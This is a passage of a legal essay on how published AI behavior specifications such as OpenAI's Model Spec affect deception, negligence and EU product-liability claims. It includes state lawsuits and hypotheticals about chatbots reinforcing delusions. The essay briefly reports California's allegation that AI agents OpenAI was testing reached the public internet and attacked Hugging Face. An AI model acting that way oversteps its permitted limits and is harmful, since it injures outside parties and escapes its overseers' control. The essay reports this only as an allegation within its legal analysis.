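OpenAI has gone further than a general warning by publishing compliance rates. The rates cover the whole Model Spec, so many of the failures must have been harmless, but a plaintiff could still tell a jury that GPT-4o broke OpenAI's rules more than a quarter of the time in the company's own tests.

### A policy read as a promise

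A published policy can also create liability if it misleads people. Every state has a consumer protection law against deceptive business practices, and many courts interpret these laws much as the Federal Trade Commission interprets the federal one. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

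A state suing under such a law usually does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular consumer relied on the statement. It also avoids much of the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product, since these laws generally cover services too. Private plaintiffs often do have to show that the statement influenced them, which would be difficult with a document as long as the Model Spec, but some are making deception claims anyway. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several people suing OpenAI, describes its claims in the coordinated California cases as "product liability, negligence and deception".

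One of Chan's arguments for publishing specs is that parents can use them to judge whether a model suits their children. If he is right, a false statement in a spec about how the model treats teenagers would be material, though OpenAI could argue that a spec is a technical document and that nobody chooses a chatbot after reading it. California's courts have applied consumer protection law to more than advertisements. In Kasky v. Nike (2002), the state's supreme court allowed a suit over press releases and letters in which Nike had defended working conditions at the factories that made its shoes.

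The difference between a firm rule and an aspiration matters more here than in negligence, because an aspiration is hard to prove false. In a 2017 securities case, Hewlett-Packard shareholders argued that the company had misled them by promoting its ethics code, after its chief executive resigned over violations of it. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because a code of ethics is inherently aspirational and does not imply that everyone at the company follows it. Consumers are not investors, but Anthropic could make the same argument about much of its constitution, which it presents as a set of ideals. It would be harder for OpenAI to make that argument about a "must not" rule for the assistant that is accompanied by a sample answer.

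Even that sentence may not be a promise. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec as instructions for an assistant, and a reasonable reader who also sees the statement that models do not yet follow it perfectly would not take it as a guarantee. A clear disclaimer can therefore matter a great deal in a deception case, if people who read the claim are also likely to see the disclaimer. A warning in the Model Spec would do little to correct an advertisement that assures parents ChatGPT is safe.

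A disclaimer can mislead if it describes an existing problem as one that might occur. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit let investors pursue such a claim against Google's parent company, whose warnings about security risks allegedly left out a flaw Google had already found. A developer would face the same objection if it wrote "our models may sometimes fall short" while its tests showed them failing in a third of conversations about suicide. OpenAI's compliance figures help it against this objection because they show roughly how often its models fail, though the same figures could hurt it in a negligence case.

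### What the states allege

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that it falsely described ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable.

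The complaints cite several kinds of reassurance from OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix mention its nonprofit status, which it has largely abandoned, its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ it claimed for its app. West Virginia alleges that OpenAI misled the public into believing that ChatGPT "puts safety first", according to Schulz (2026) in *AG McCuskey Sues Makers Of ChatGPT For Violating Consumer Protection Laws*. The states also contrast OpenAI's marketing with its conduct, and Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes the core allegation as marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up safety testing.

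Arkansas accuses OpenAI of knowing about serious risks, including encouragement of suicide and delusions, while selling the chatbot as suitable for teenagers. The state wants $10,000 per violation, repayment to users and an order stopping tests of OpenAI's most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the suits by pointing to its protections for teenagers and saying that no system is perfect. The second point is essentially the disclaimer in the Model Spec, and it answers a claim that OpenAI promised perfection but not a claim that it concealed known risks.

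None of the reassurances that Bernard and Hendrix name comes from the Model Spec. The complaints may still cite it somewhere, since Arkansas's alone runs to 73 pages, but the states' main targets seem to be OpenAI's broader claims about safety.

Florida, which sued in June, does cite the spec. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) argues that the state's courts have jurisdiction over the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, partly because the Foundation publishes the "Model Specifications", which it describes as setting "the policies and requirements" for developing and deploying ChatGPT. That description treats the document as binding, whereas OpenAI presents it as a statement of intended behavior. If a court accepted Florida's description, plaintiffs elsewhere could quote it to argue that a model violated requirements rather than fell short of a goal.

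Florida cites other material to argue that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable: a web page calling safety "core to our mission", LinkedIn posts reassuring parents, and advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm. The Florida Attorney General's Office objects that the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. OpenAI discloses this in the Model Spec, but few people who see the advertisements will read it.

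California sued OpenAI on November 16, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026), over a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* combines the two uses of a company's policies. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly claiming to have appropriate safeguards, and supports this by alleging that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

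These are allegations, and no court appears to have decided whether a published behavior specification is a representation to consumers.

### Vague rules and clear ones

A lawyer who wanted only to minimize deception claims would probably advise a developer to publish a vague spec, because a statement that a model "should care about users' wellbeing" is hard to disprove. A vague rule also gives the plaintiff's lawyer in a negligence case less to quote alongside a damaging chat log.

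The developer could keep its detailed rules in a private document for engineers, who need precise instructions to train and test a model, but this would protect it only partly. A plaintiff can obtain the private rules in discovery and use them as Wright used the store manual, which Wal-Mart had written for employees rather than customers. California's suit suggests that a state may also compare the private rules with the company's public assurances. If a developer publishes "we have strong safeguards," its private rules could contradict that claim. The state suits so far seem to rely much more on such broad assurances than on detailed rules.

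Clear rules also help in defense. A developer that can show it identified a risk, wrote a specific rule, trained its model on the rule and measured the results has good evidence of reasonable care. The same evidence helps rebut a claim for punitive damages, because it suggests the developer did not consciously disregard the danger. A developer with a vague rule would struggle to prove any of this, since there would be little to measure. But compliance is not a complete defense. Under *Wright*, a company can follow its own rules and still be negligent if the rules were inadequate.

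This defense probably helps an AI developer less than it helps a store. Suppose a spec requires the model to offer a crisis line whenever a user mentions suicide, and the model does so in 98% of a million such conversations. The other 20,000 violate the rule, and the people harmed in them have the strongest reason to sue. The 98% record is still relevant because reasonable care does not require perfection, but the jury will spend most of the trial on one of the failures. The model may also follow one rule while breaking another, as ChatGPT may have done with Adam Raine.

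Whether publishing a rule helps or hurts the developer therefore depends on how reliably the model follows it. If the model nearly always does, a clear public rule is useful evidence for the developer and a true statement to consumers. If the model often does not, the rule helps plaintiffs with both injury and deception claims. That gives a developer a reason to delay publishing a stricter rule until the model has been trained to follow it reliably. Alternatively, the developer could publish the rule immediately and disclose that the model does not yet follow it reliably. The disclosure would help against a deception claim, but a plaintiff injured in the meantime could use it to prove that the developer knew the model was unreliable and kept offering it.

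## England, Canada and Australia: later precautions heard but not treated as admissions

The idea behind the American exclusionary rule came from England. In Hart v. Lancashire and Yorkshire Railway (1869), a railway company had improved its track after an accident, and Baron Bramwell refused to count the improvement against it. He held that "people do not furnish evidence against themselves simply by adopting a new plan" and called the opposite view barbarous. The same passage contains his remark about the world growing wiser, which the drafters of US Federal Rule 407 later borrowed.

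The British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Post-Accident Remedial Measures* (2004) sets that passage beside one from Beever v. Hanson, Dale & Co. (1890). In Beever, Lord Coleridge imagined a place that stands unfenced for a hundred years until somebody falls, and the owner, being sensible and humane, then puts up a fence. Coleridge thought it unjust to make "the good feeling and right principle of a man evidence against him".

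Both judges were describing what a repair proves. But if a repair is no evidence of negligence, a judge has little reason to let a jury hear about it, and courts on both sides of the Atlantic began excluding such evidence. By 1892 the US Supreme Court found only two states, Pennsylvania and Kansas, that let plaintiffs use later changes to prove earlier negligence. The Americans then added the argument about encouraging repairs and codified the exclusion.

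England never wrote such a code. Civil juries became rare there, so judges seldom had to decide what to keep from jurors, and Bramwell's remark survived mainly as advice about how much weight to give evidence of later precautions. The case summary *Hart v Lancashire and Yorkshire Rly Co* notes that the Commercial Court cited the remark as recently as 2010, in a dispute over contaminated butane.

### Hearing the evidence and drawing the inference

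Suppose the heater company adds its tip-over switch a month after the fire. An exclusionary rule stops the owner from telling the jury about the switch to prove carelessness. A limit on inference lets the court hear about the switch but not conclude that the company must have been at fault just because it added the switch.

If the switch cost two dollars and took a week to fit, the owner can still use it to show that the company could have fitted it before the fire. She then needs other evidence, such as earlier complaints, to show that a careful company would have seen the danger and acted. In an American federal court, she could use the switch this way only if the company disputed that fitting it was feasible. England, Australia and most of Canada don't require such a dispute.

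### English practice

A judge sitting alone tries almost every English negligence case. The Civil Procedure Rules let the judge exclude admissible evidence, for instance to save time, but have no special rule for later precautions. The judge therefore normally hears what the defendant later changed and explains in a written judgment how much it mattered. Modern English judges seem to have written little about this practice, perhaps because the parties have little to dispute.

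English judges do discuss the cost of the precaution. In James v. White Lion Hotel (2021), the Court of Appeal considered a fall from a hotel bedroom window. According to Bevan Brittan's *The White Lion Appellant v James Respondent 2021 Court of Appeal*, the court found that a risk assessment would have identified that the sash window was defective and opened fully above an unusually low sill. The hotel could have fitted devices to limit the opening, at negligible cost and with no significant loss of social value.

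A court can learn the price of a window restrictor from a catalog, so it hardly needs to know what the hotel did afterward. No catalog gives the price of training a chatbot to stop reinforcing delusions. The developer's own later revision, and the records of the work behind it, may be the best evidence anyone has. Later precautions could therefore matter more in an English negligence case about AI than they do in most cases about buildings. (British product liability claims come under a separate statute, which has its own clause on later, safer products.)

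### Canada

The leading Canadian case, Sandhu v. Wellington Place Apartments (Ontario Court of Appeal, 2008), also involved a window. A small child, Harvinder Sandhu, fell from a fifth-floor apartment and suffered a severe brain injury. The owners repaired the window screens quickly and cheaply, and five days after the fall they installed safety latches throughout the building. The jury heard about both measures and awarded the family more than $12.9 million. The owners appealed, arguing among other things that the trial judge should have excluded evidence of the repairs.

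The appeal court disagreed. It reasoned that the low cost and ease of fitting latches helped show whether the owners had been reasonable in not fitting them earlier. The quick repair of the screens could also show that the owners' inspection before the accident had been inadequate.

Preszler Law's *Expanding the Historical Scope of the “Remedial Measures” Doctrine* quotes the test from *Sandhu*: the judge "must balance the probative value of that evidence against its prejudicial effect". Probative value is how much the evidence helps prove something in dispute. Prejudice includes the risk that jurors will misuse the evidence and the time it will add to the trial. The judge may also consider the concern that defendants will stop making repairs. The *Sandhu* court noted that other courts had tended to discount this concern, and held that it could not justify exclusion by itself.

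British Columbia's courts had already reached a similar position. In Cominco v. Westinghouse (1979), a case about a fire at a zinc plant, Justice Seaton declined to create a rule excluding evidence of later precautions. He did not believe a defendant would "expose other persons to injury and himself to further lawsuits" to avoid a "rather tenuous argument" about admitting fault. The California Supreme Court had made a similar prediction about mass producers in Ault, but neither court had data to support it.

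In Anderson v. Maple Ridge (1992), a driver went through an intersection without stopping and blamed the position of the stop sign. The municipality later moved the sign closer to the road, and accidents fell. The appeal court held that the driver should have had the chance to prove both facts. The fall in accidents makes the move much more persuasive as evidence, because it shows that the change worked. Similarly, if an AI developer's tests showed that harmful replies dropped from 12% to 3% after a revision, that would suggest the developer could have prevented some of them earlier.

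Other Canadian judges have stayed closer to the American approach. In Ryan v. Victoria, a motorcyclist's tire got trapped in railway tracks in a city street. The trial judge held in 1994 that the city's later measures were inadmissible to prove negligence, but considered them when assessing the defendants' claims about what improvements were possible. The judge followed MacKay v. Saskatoon (1960). In that case, Saskatchewan's appeal court quoted Bramwell and regretted that lanterns placed around an excavation after an accident had influenced nearly all the plaintiff's evidence. By 1987 the same court was letting trial judges decide whether to admit evidence of later precautions and how much weight to give it.

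The British Columbia Law Institute wanted its province to adopt a rule excluding evidence of later precautions. It worried that a ski slope operator might put off new safety measures after an accident, and that a lawyer might have to advise a client "not to do what ought to be done". These examples were hypothetical, and the Institute did not identify an operator who had done so. It also conceded that its rule might seldom exclude the evidence completely, since a plaintiff could usually offer it for another purpose.

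British Columbia does not appear to have enacted the proposal. In Telford v. School District 42 (2018), a judge there relied on *Sandhu* in a suit over alleged sexual abuse at a school in the early 1990s. The judge let witnesses who had attended several years later describe the school, because their evidence might show whether its practices had changed and whether the earlier ones had been good enough. Preszler Law argues that the decision extends *Sandhu* from physical repairs to institutional practices. A behavior spec is more like a school's practices than a physical repair, but the decision is weak authority because it came from one trial judge in a case the plaintiff lost.

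Canadian plaintiffs can also ask about later changes before trial. In *Algoma Central Railway v. Fraser (Herb) and Associates Ltd. et al*, as summarized by vLex, a ship caught fire during repairs. Ontario's Divisional Court, with one judge dissenting, ordered the defendants to answer questions about the fire safety procedures they adopted afterward.

### New South Wales

A statute in New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, limits what can be inferred from later precautions. Under section 5C(c) of the *Civil Liability Act 2002 No 22* (2002), a defendant's later action that would have avoided a risk of harm if taken earlier "does not of itself give rise to or affect liability" for the risk, and "does not of itself constitute an admission of liability".

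The words "of itself" let a judge consider the later action together with other evidence. By contrast, section 69 of the Act makes an apology inadmissible as evidence of fault, so the legislature was willing to exclude evidence in some cases. If a developer published an apology along with a stricter rule, it could have the apology excluded as evidence of fault, but not the rule.

The plaintiff still has to prove negligence under section 5B, which requires that the risk was foreseeable and "not insignificant" and that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have taken the precaution. Courts weigh the probability and seriousness of the harm against the burden of the precaution and the social value of the activity. Under section 5C(a), that burden includes the burden of avoiding similar risks. An AI developer could therefore argue that the burden of a rule about one kind of delusion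 includes the burden of comparable rules for many others, since reasonable care would require those too.

In Youkhana v. Di Veroli (2010), a sales consultant slipped on old timber stairs. The building's owners put non-slip strips on the stairs within weeks and added aluminum edging in 2006, after she had sued. Mondaq's *Plaintiff fails to use rule in Jones v Dunkel and Section 5C* (2010) reports that she cited these measures as cheap steps the owners could have taken sooner. She also argued that section 5C(c) did not cover the edging because the strips had already changed the risk, but the Court of Appeal rejected that argument. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that revises its spec twice after an injury.

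She lost mainly because the rest of her evidence was weak. The stairs were well lit and not very steep, and she had no proof of earlier falls or complaints. A factory worker won a year later in Mungis v. Still, according to a case note on Mondaq. He had left a lever on a plastics machine in the wrong position, and later that day the access door flew open and struck him. The company then fitted an automatic lever. The trial judge acknowledged section 5C(c) but did not think the new lever entirely irrelevant. The lever was cheap and practical, and the company had never instructed the worker about the danger. The Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence and a 25% reduction in damages for his own carelessness.

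Australia's highest court, the High Court, explained the same limit in Kuhl v. Zurich (2011), a case from Western Australia about a worker whose arm was sucked into an industrial vacuum hose. Soon after the accident, the hose was fitted with a "break box" that let in air to cut the suction. The majority held that the change showed "what could have been done, not what should have been done". Whether the supplier should have made the change earlier depended on matters such as expense and other disadvantages. The supplier, which offered no evidence of either, lost the case.

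It made no difference that the changes came from another company's accident investigation. A competitor's stricter specification could therefore be evidence here, as it could under Rule 407.

### One revision in three courts

Suppose a user comes to harm in June after a model agrees for weeks that his neighbors are poisoning him. In July the developer publishes a stricter revision of its behavior specification, under which the model should not affirm such beliefs and should suggest talking to someone the user trusts. The user sues for negligence.

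An English judge would hear about the revision and could infer that the developer was able to write the rule within a month. If training records showed that the model then behaved better, she could also infer that the safeguard worked and estimate its cost. She should not infer that the developer had admitted fault, or that it should have foreseen in May what it learned in June. The developer may have finished within a month because the fix was easy, or because its engineers had been working on it since February. If it proves the February start to show how hard the work was, it also proves that it knew of the danger four months before the injury.

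In Ontario, a judge sitting with a jury would first weigh the revision's value against the risk of misuse. She would probably admit it, because it concerns the same danger and takes little time to explain. She might hesitate if the release contained forty other edits that took the lawyers days to explain. Following *Sandhu*, the jurors could infer that a developer able to find and fix the fault by July should have found it before June. That inference is weaker here than it was for the window screens, because a landlord can see a bad screen, but a model's tendency to agree with delusions may appear only after hundreds of messages.

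A judge in New South Wales could not find the developer negligent based on the revision alone. She could use it as evidence that the precaution was available, but she would need other evidence that the risk was foreseeable and the burden reasonable. After *Kuhl*, the developer would be wise to present its own evidence about the burden, such as evidence that the new rule made the model dismiss people who really did have dangerous neighbors. This will be much easier to prove if the developer recorded the stricter rule's drawbacks when adopting it.

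### Trial without a jury

Excluding evidence accomplishes less with a judge sitting alone than with a jury, because the judge has to read the evidence to decide whether to exclude it. The judge also has to give reasons, which an appeal court can check, whereas a jury usually returns a verdict without explanation. In Dahl v. Liberty Investments (1997), a British Columbia case about a fall on steps to a pool deck, the owner had used the plaintiff's statement of claim as a checklist for repairs. The judge instructed himself in the judgment that he could not find an admission of liability on that basis alone.

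The absence of a jury only partly answers the objection about prejudice, since a judge also knows the outcome and may find the danger more obvious than it was. It also doesn't explain the Canadian position, because the Ontario court approved the use of the evidence in *Sandhu* after a jury trial.

Trial by judge alone does even less to address deterrence. A company that would delay a safety measure for fear of a jury might also delay it for fear of a judge, if it expected the judge to give the measure much weight. The owners in *Sandhu* and *Youkhana* made their repairs within days or weeks, although no exclusionary rule protected them. This is only weak evidence that the law deters nobody, because when a defendant puts off a repair, the court has no repair to consider. Comparing how quickly similar companies fix similar hazards in Ontario and in an American state with an exclusionary rule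 would be more informative, but nobody appears to have done this.

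## The EU Product Liability Directive of 2024

OpenAI can still argue in California that ChatGPT is not a product, but that argument will be much harder to make in the European Union. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and defines products to include software. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software.

According to the recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products*, adopted in 2024, software is a product even if people use it through the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system is a manufacturer. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of a directive that guide courts but do not bind them on their own.

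The same recital leaves developers one argument, because it excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from product liability. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar distinction under the old directive, in a case about an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave a horseradish poultice on for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice injured her skin, but the court held that the advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's harmful reply is also just bad advice. But a chatbot composes its replies by running software, unlike a newspaper, which prints one text for everyone, and another recital refers to the public's legitimate expectation that software is designed to prevent "hazardous product behaviour". The claimant seems to have the better argument, though no court has decided the point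 under the new directive.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, including death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. A user could qualify if they needed treatment for a delusion, but not if they were merely upset. The directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages, so proof that a developer knew about a danger helps a claimant less than it helps the Raines.

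### Dates and national laws

EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into their own law. The new rules cover products that companies place on the market after December 8, a date the EU changed from December 9 in a correction in May. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, including the chatbots people use now.

An update can bring an older product under the new rules if it amounts to a "substantial modification". Where product safety law sets no other test, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. A revision that loosens a spec might qualify, but one that tightens it rarely would, because it should reduce risk.

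Few countries were ready by late summer. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey published less than four months before the deadline, sorted the 27 member states into four groups:

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
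| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known movement | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since finished implementing the directive. Its parliament passed the law on October 8 and the government published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until November 12, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament as of December 4. Other countries may also have made progress since the survey, particularly Slovakia and the Netherlands, whose parliaments were already considering bills. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, as the law firm CMS notes in *Transposition Time*.

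If a country misses the deadline, an injured user generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. Judges there would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they could.

### The better-product clause

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7(3), a court may not find a product defective "for the sole reason" that a better one, including an update or upgrade, exists or comes later. A recital applies this rule to software, so releasing an update does not in itself show that the previous version was defective.

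A European judge can therefore hear evidence of the heater company's later switch but cannot find the old heater defective on that basis alone. Australian law has a similar limit in negligence cases.

The EU's reasons differ from those behind Rule 407. The recital mentions consumer choice, innovation and access to new technology, but not the fear that companies will delay repairs to avoid creating evidence. The clause protects a company that sells a basic model alongside a safer, more expensive one, and incidentally protects a developer that revises a spec.

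The directive's rule that a product is not defective solely because a better one exists does not cover everything a developer might publish with a revision. If a changelog reports that the old model encouraged delusions in one out of ten test conversations, that figure is direct evidence of how safe the old model was, and a claimant can use it without comparing the old model to a better product.

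Another part of Article 7 requires courts to consider recalls and other safety interventions by the manufacturer. A developer that withdraws a model because it is harming users has clearly intervened, and one that urgently retrains the model probably has too. The retraining would then count as an update under one provision and an intervention under the other. The result should be the same either way because, according to a recital, interventions do not by themselves create a presumption of defect. In both cases the judge may give the change some weight but needs other evidence to find a defect.

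In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled on a case about pacemakers. The manufacturer had found that a seal might degrade and had advised doctors to consider replacing the devices. Health insurers sued to recover the cost of the replacements. The court held that if devices in a production series have a potential defect, a judge may treat every device in the series as defective without proof that a particular one has failed. The new directive's recitals adopt this approach. Someone suing over a chatbot could argue that all users of the same model version have products from the same series. The developer could respond that a pacemaker's seal is either sound or not, while a model's faults may appear only in certain conversations.

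### Origins in 1985 and 1987

The clause comes from Article 6 of the 1985 directive, which the European Union's correlation table matches to the new Article 7. The 1985 version covered only better products that came later. The 2024 version also covers better products already on the market, so a claimant cannot win just by showing that a competitor's chatbot already followed a stricter rule. It also expressly includes updates.

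The United Kingdom implemented the 1985 directive through the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which still applies after Brexit. Under section 3, a court does not have to infer a defect "from the fact alone" that a product supplied later is safer. Read literally, this is weaker than the EU version, because it leaves a judge free to draw an inference that the directive forbids. English courts have usually read the Act in line with the directive, so the difference may not matter in practice. The Act may not cover a hosted chatbot anyway, because it defines a product as goods or electricity.

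No reported case in the EU or the UK appears to have been decided on the words "sole reason" or "fact alone", probably because claimants rarely rely only on the existence of a later product. They also bring an expert, accident records or the broken item, and the clause then no longer decides the case.

Two English cases show how judges treat what people learn after a product is sold. In Abouzaid v. Mothercare (2000), an elastic strap on a sleeping bag for a child's pushchair sprang back and injured a 12-year-old boy's eye. The Court of Appeal accepted that the company had not been negligent, because it could not reasonably have recognized the danger in 1990. But the court held that the product was defective, because the public was entitled to expect a safe strap even then. In Gee v. DePuy (2018), a case about metal hip implants, the High Court judged the level of safety the public could expect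 as of the date of supply, but held that everything known by the time of trial could help show whether the implants had met it. On this approach, a developer's later tests of an old model could be very useful to a claimant, although the existence of a better model proves little.

### Court-ordered disclosure

Many European courts have never had anything like American discovery, so a company could often keep its internal documents out of a lawsuit. Article 9 changes this by requiring courts to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. For an AI developer, that could include unpublished versions of its spec, comments on drafts, user complaints and test results.

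A disclosure order must be necessary and proportionate. According to a recital, it should also avoid "non-specific searches", so a claimant harmed by a delusion could probably get the drafts of the rule on delusions but not every comment on the whole spec. Judges can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees a document or attends a hearing. They can also require the defendant to compile or explain technical evidence, which would help a claimant faced with millions of lines of test logs.

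Reed Smith warns companies that in many EU countries legal privilege does not cover communications with in-house lawyers. If one of the OpenAI lawyers who review changes to the Model Spec advised delaying a safety rule because of a pending lawsuit, a European court might order the company to hand over that advice, which would probably be privileged in an American court.

An unpublished revision is therefore less likely to stay private in Europe than it used to be. Publishing still matters at the start of a case, when the claimant has to show that the claim is plausible but has no internal documents yet. A published rule on the same kind of harm would help her do that, but the chat log she already has may well be enough.

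### Presumptions of defect and causation

The claimant normally has to prove defect, harm and causation, but Article 10 requires courts to presume some of these in several situations. The developer can rebut each presumption with evidence.

A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required. This is the main penalty for secrecy, and it could hurt a developer's case more than the withheld document would have. The court also presumes a defect if the product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A spec is voluntary, so violating it does not trigger this second presumption unless the law separately requires the same behavior.

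The directive also presumes that a product is defective when an "obvious malfunction" causes the damage. The recital's example is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. A chatbot that helps a teenager write a suicide note might be comparable. The claimant could cite the developer's rule against enabling self-harm to show that the software was not working as intended. The developer would point to its warnings that the model doesn't always follow the spec, but those warnings might only show that it expected malfunctions. For subtler failures, such as being too agreeable with a user who is becoming manic, the claimant would have difficulty proving that the malfunction was obvious.

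If a claimant proves a defect and the harm is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. Under the recital, courts judge what is typical mainly from similar cases. The presumption may therefore help claimants less when the product is a chatbot than when it is a glass bottle. Doctors know what broken glass does to a hand, but there are few reliable studies of how often a chatbot's agreement makes a delusion worse.

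The broadest presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. According to the recitals, she does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes her case hard to prove. Reed Smith reports that the bills in Finland and Sweden use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which may lower the threshold.

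A spec revision could help a claimant show that a defect is "likely". It should not be enough by itself, because a judge could then presume a defect from nothing but an update, which would make the better-product clause meaningless. The revision might be enough when combined with a chat log and a dozen similar complaints. In such a case the clause would have little practical effect, because each piece of evidence counts for more under the lower standard of proof.

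### Updates, missing updates and the maker's control

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by proving that a defect had probably appeared after the product was sold. Article 11 of the new directive keeps this defense but limits it. While a product is still within the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer cannot use the defense for a defect that comes from software, an update, or a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, so a developer that hosts its own chatbot remains in control of it.

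A developer that loosens its spec and retrains its model in May cannot argue that the model was safe when it launched in January. A developer that leaves its model unchanged while new dangers emerge cannot argue this either, so it gains nothing by not updating. A recital adds that the directive "does not impose any obligation" to provide updates. Failing to update is therefore not a wrong in itself, and the claimant still has to show that the product was unsafe.

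The directive is less clear about which missing updates count. The recital on this subject is mostly about cybersecurity, so a developer could argue that the provision covers only security patches. But the article itself refers to safety without that limit, and articles prevail over recitals.

Control also affects the date on which a court judges safety. For most products this is the date of sale. If the maker keeps control, it is the date when control ends, which for a hosted chatbot may be after the trial. Read literally, this rule would let a court judge a reply from May by the standards of the following year. A more sensible reading would use the date of the harm, since that is when the product had to be safe. The text does not settle which reading is correct, and the answer will determine how much a later revision helps a claimant.

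A manufacturer has another defense if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. What the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant. The relevant period continues after launch for as long as the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A developer that investigates a problem may lose this defense by finding it, but one that avoids investigating will lose it anyway when a competitor or university publishes the same finding. Finland does not allow the defense, while Germany keeps it for most products.

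Disclaimers and terms of use give manufacturers little protection. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract, and according to the recitals, a warning alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, including by children. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission would therefore be weaker under the directive, although a court may reduce damages if the user was at fault.

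### The German duty to monitor products

The directive leaves national negligence law in place. The German government's bill (Bundestag *Drucksache 21/4297*) explains that the new liability exists alongside negligence claims under section 823 of the Civil Code. German courts have used that section to develop a duty to monitor products after sale. A manufacturer has to collect complaints, follow accident reports and research about its product, and respond to dangers it finds. Depending on the danger, it may have to warn users, change the design for future sales or recall what it has sold.

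In 1986 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer's duty to watch for dangers may extend to accessories that other companies make. It applied the duty to Honda after a man died riding a motorcycle fitted with another company's fairing. By analogy, an AI developer might have to watch for dangers from companion apps that other companies build on its model.

The same court limited this duty in 2008, in a case about electrically adjustable home-care beds that could catch fire or trap the user. An insurer had paid to retrofit its beds and wanted the manufacturer to reimburse it. The court rejected the claim. It held that a manufacturer must do what is needed to protect people from the danger, and that a warning is often enough, but that it does not have to give every buyer an improved product for free.

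That reasoning favors users of a hosted chatbot more than it favored the insurer. A warning may do little for someone who is losing touch with reality, and the developer can give every user the improved model remotely. If training can fix the problem, a German court would probably expect the developer to use it.

The duty also produces evidence, because a court can order a company to disclose the complaints it collects. But failing to collect them is itself careless. A developer that ignores complaints and faces a claim that it neglected its duty is usually in a worse position than one that revises its spec and faces some evidence that the old version was worse.

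### A chatbot revised after complaints

Suppose a developer launches a chatbot in Germany in February 2027. By the end of April, 60 users have complained that it agrees with their belief that relatives are poisoning them. A woman in Munich has been having such conversations with it for weeks. She stops eating at home, and in May doctors admit her to a psychiatric ward. In July the developer adds a rule to its spec against affirming such beliefs, retrains the model, and publishes the rule with a short explanation. The woman sues the developer in September.

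The new law applies because the developer launched the chatbot after December 8, 2026. The claimant's diagnosis counts as personal injury. The court will probably reject the developer's argument that the replies were only information. If the developer is based outside the EU, she may also be able to sue the chatbot's importer or the developer's authorized representative in the EU.

Her lawyer presents the chat log and the July rule. The judge cannot find the February model defective solely because the July model is better, but considers the claim plausible and orders the developer to disclose the complaints it received, its drafts of the rule and its test results. The disclosed records show that the model affirmed delusions in 18% of long test conversations in April and in 4% after the July retraining.

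The 18% figure is the strongest evidence of a defect, and it would exist even without the revision. The 4% figure shows that the developer could make a safer model by July, but not that the public was entitled to one in May. The developer might answer that no company's model did better at the time, or that the retraining made the model worse in other ways. The judge would have to weigh these arguments against the 60 complaints, which also make it hard for the developer to claim that nobody could have discovered the problem before May.

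Causation is likely to be the hardest question to decide. She may have had the delusion before she first used the chatbot, and the developer can use her medical history to rebut any presumption. The July revision does not affect causation.

If the developer had withheld the drafts, the judge could have presumed the defect. If it had made no revision, the woman could not have used the July rule and the 4% figure as evidence, but she would still have had her chat log, the complaints and the April tests. The developer would have kept running a model that it knew affirmed delusions in 18% of long test conversations. A user harmed in October could bring the same claim, and could add a negligence claim based on five months of inaction after the woman's injury.

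## Experiments on how jurors use later safety changes

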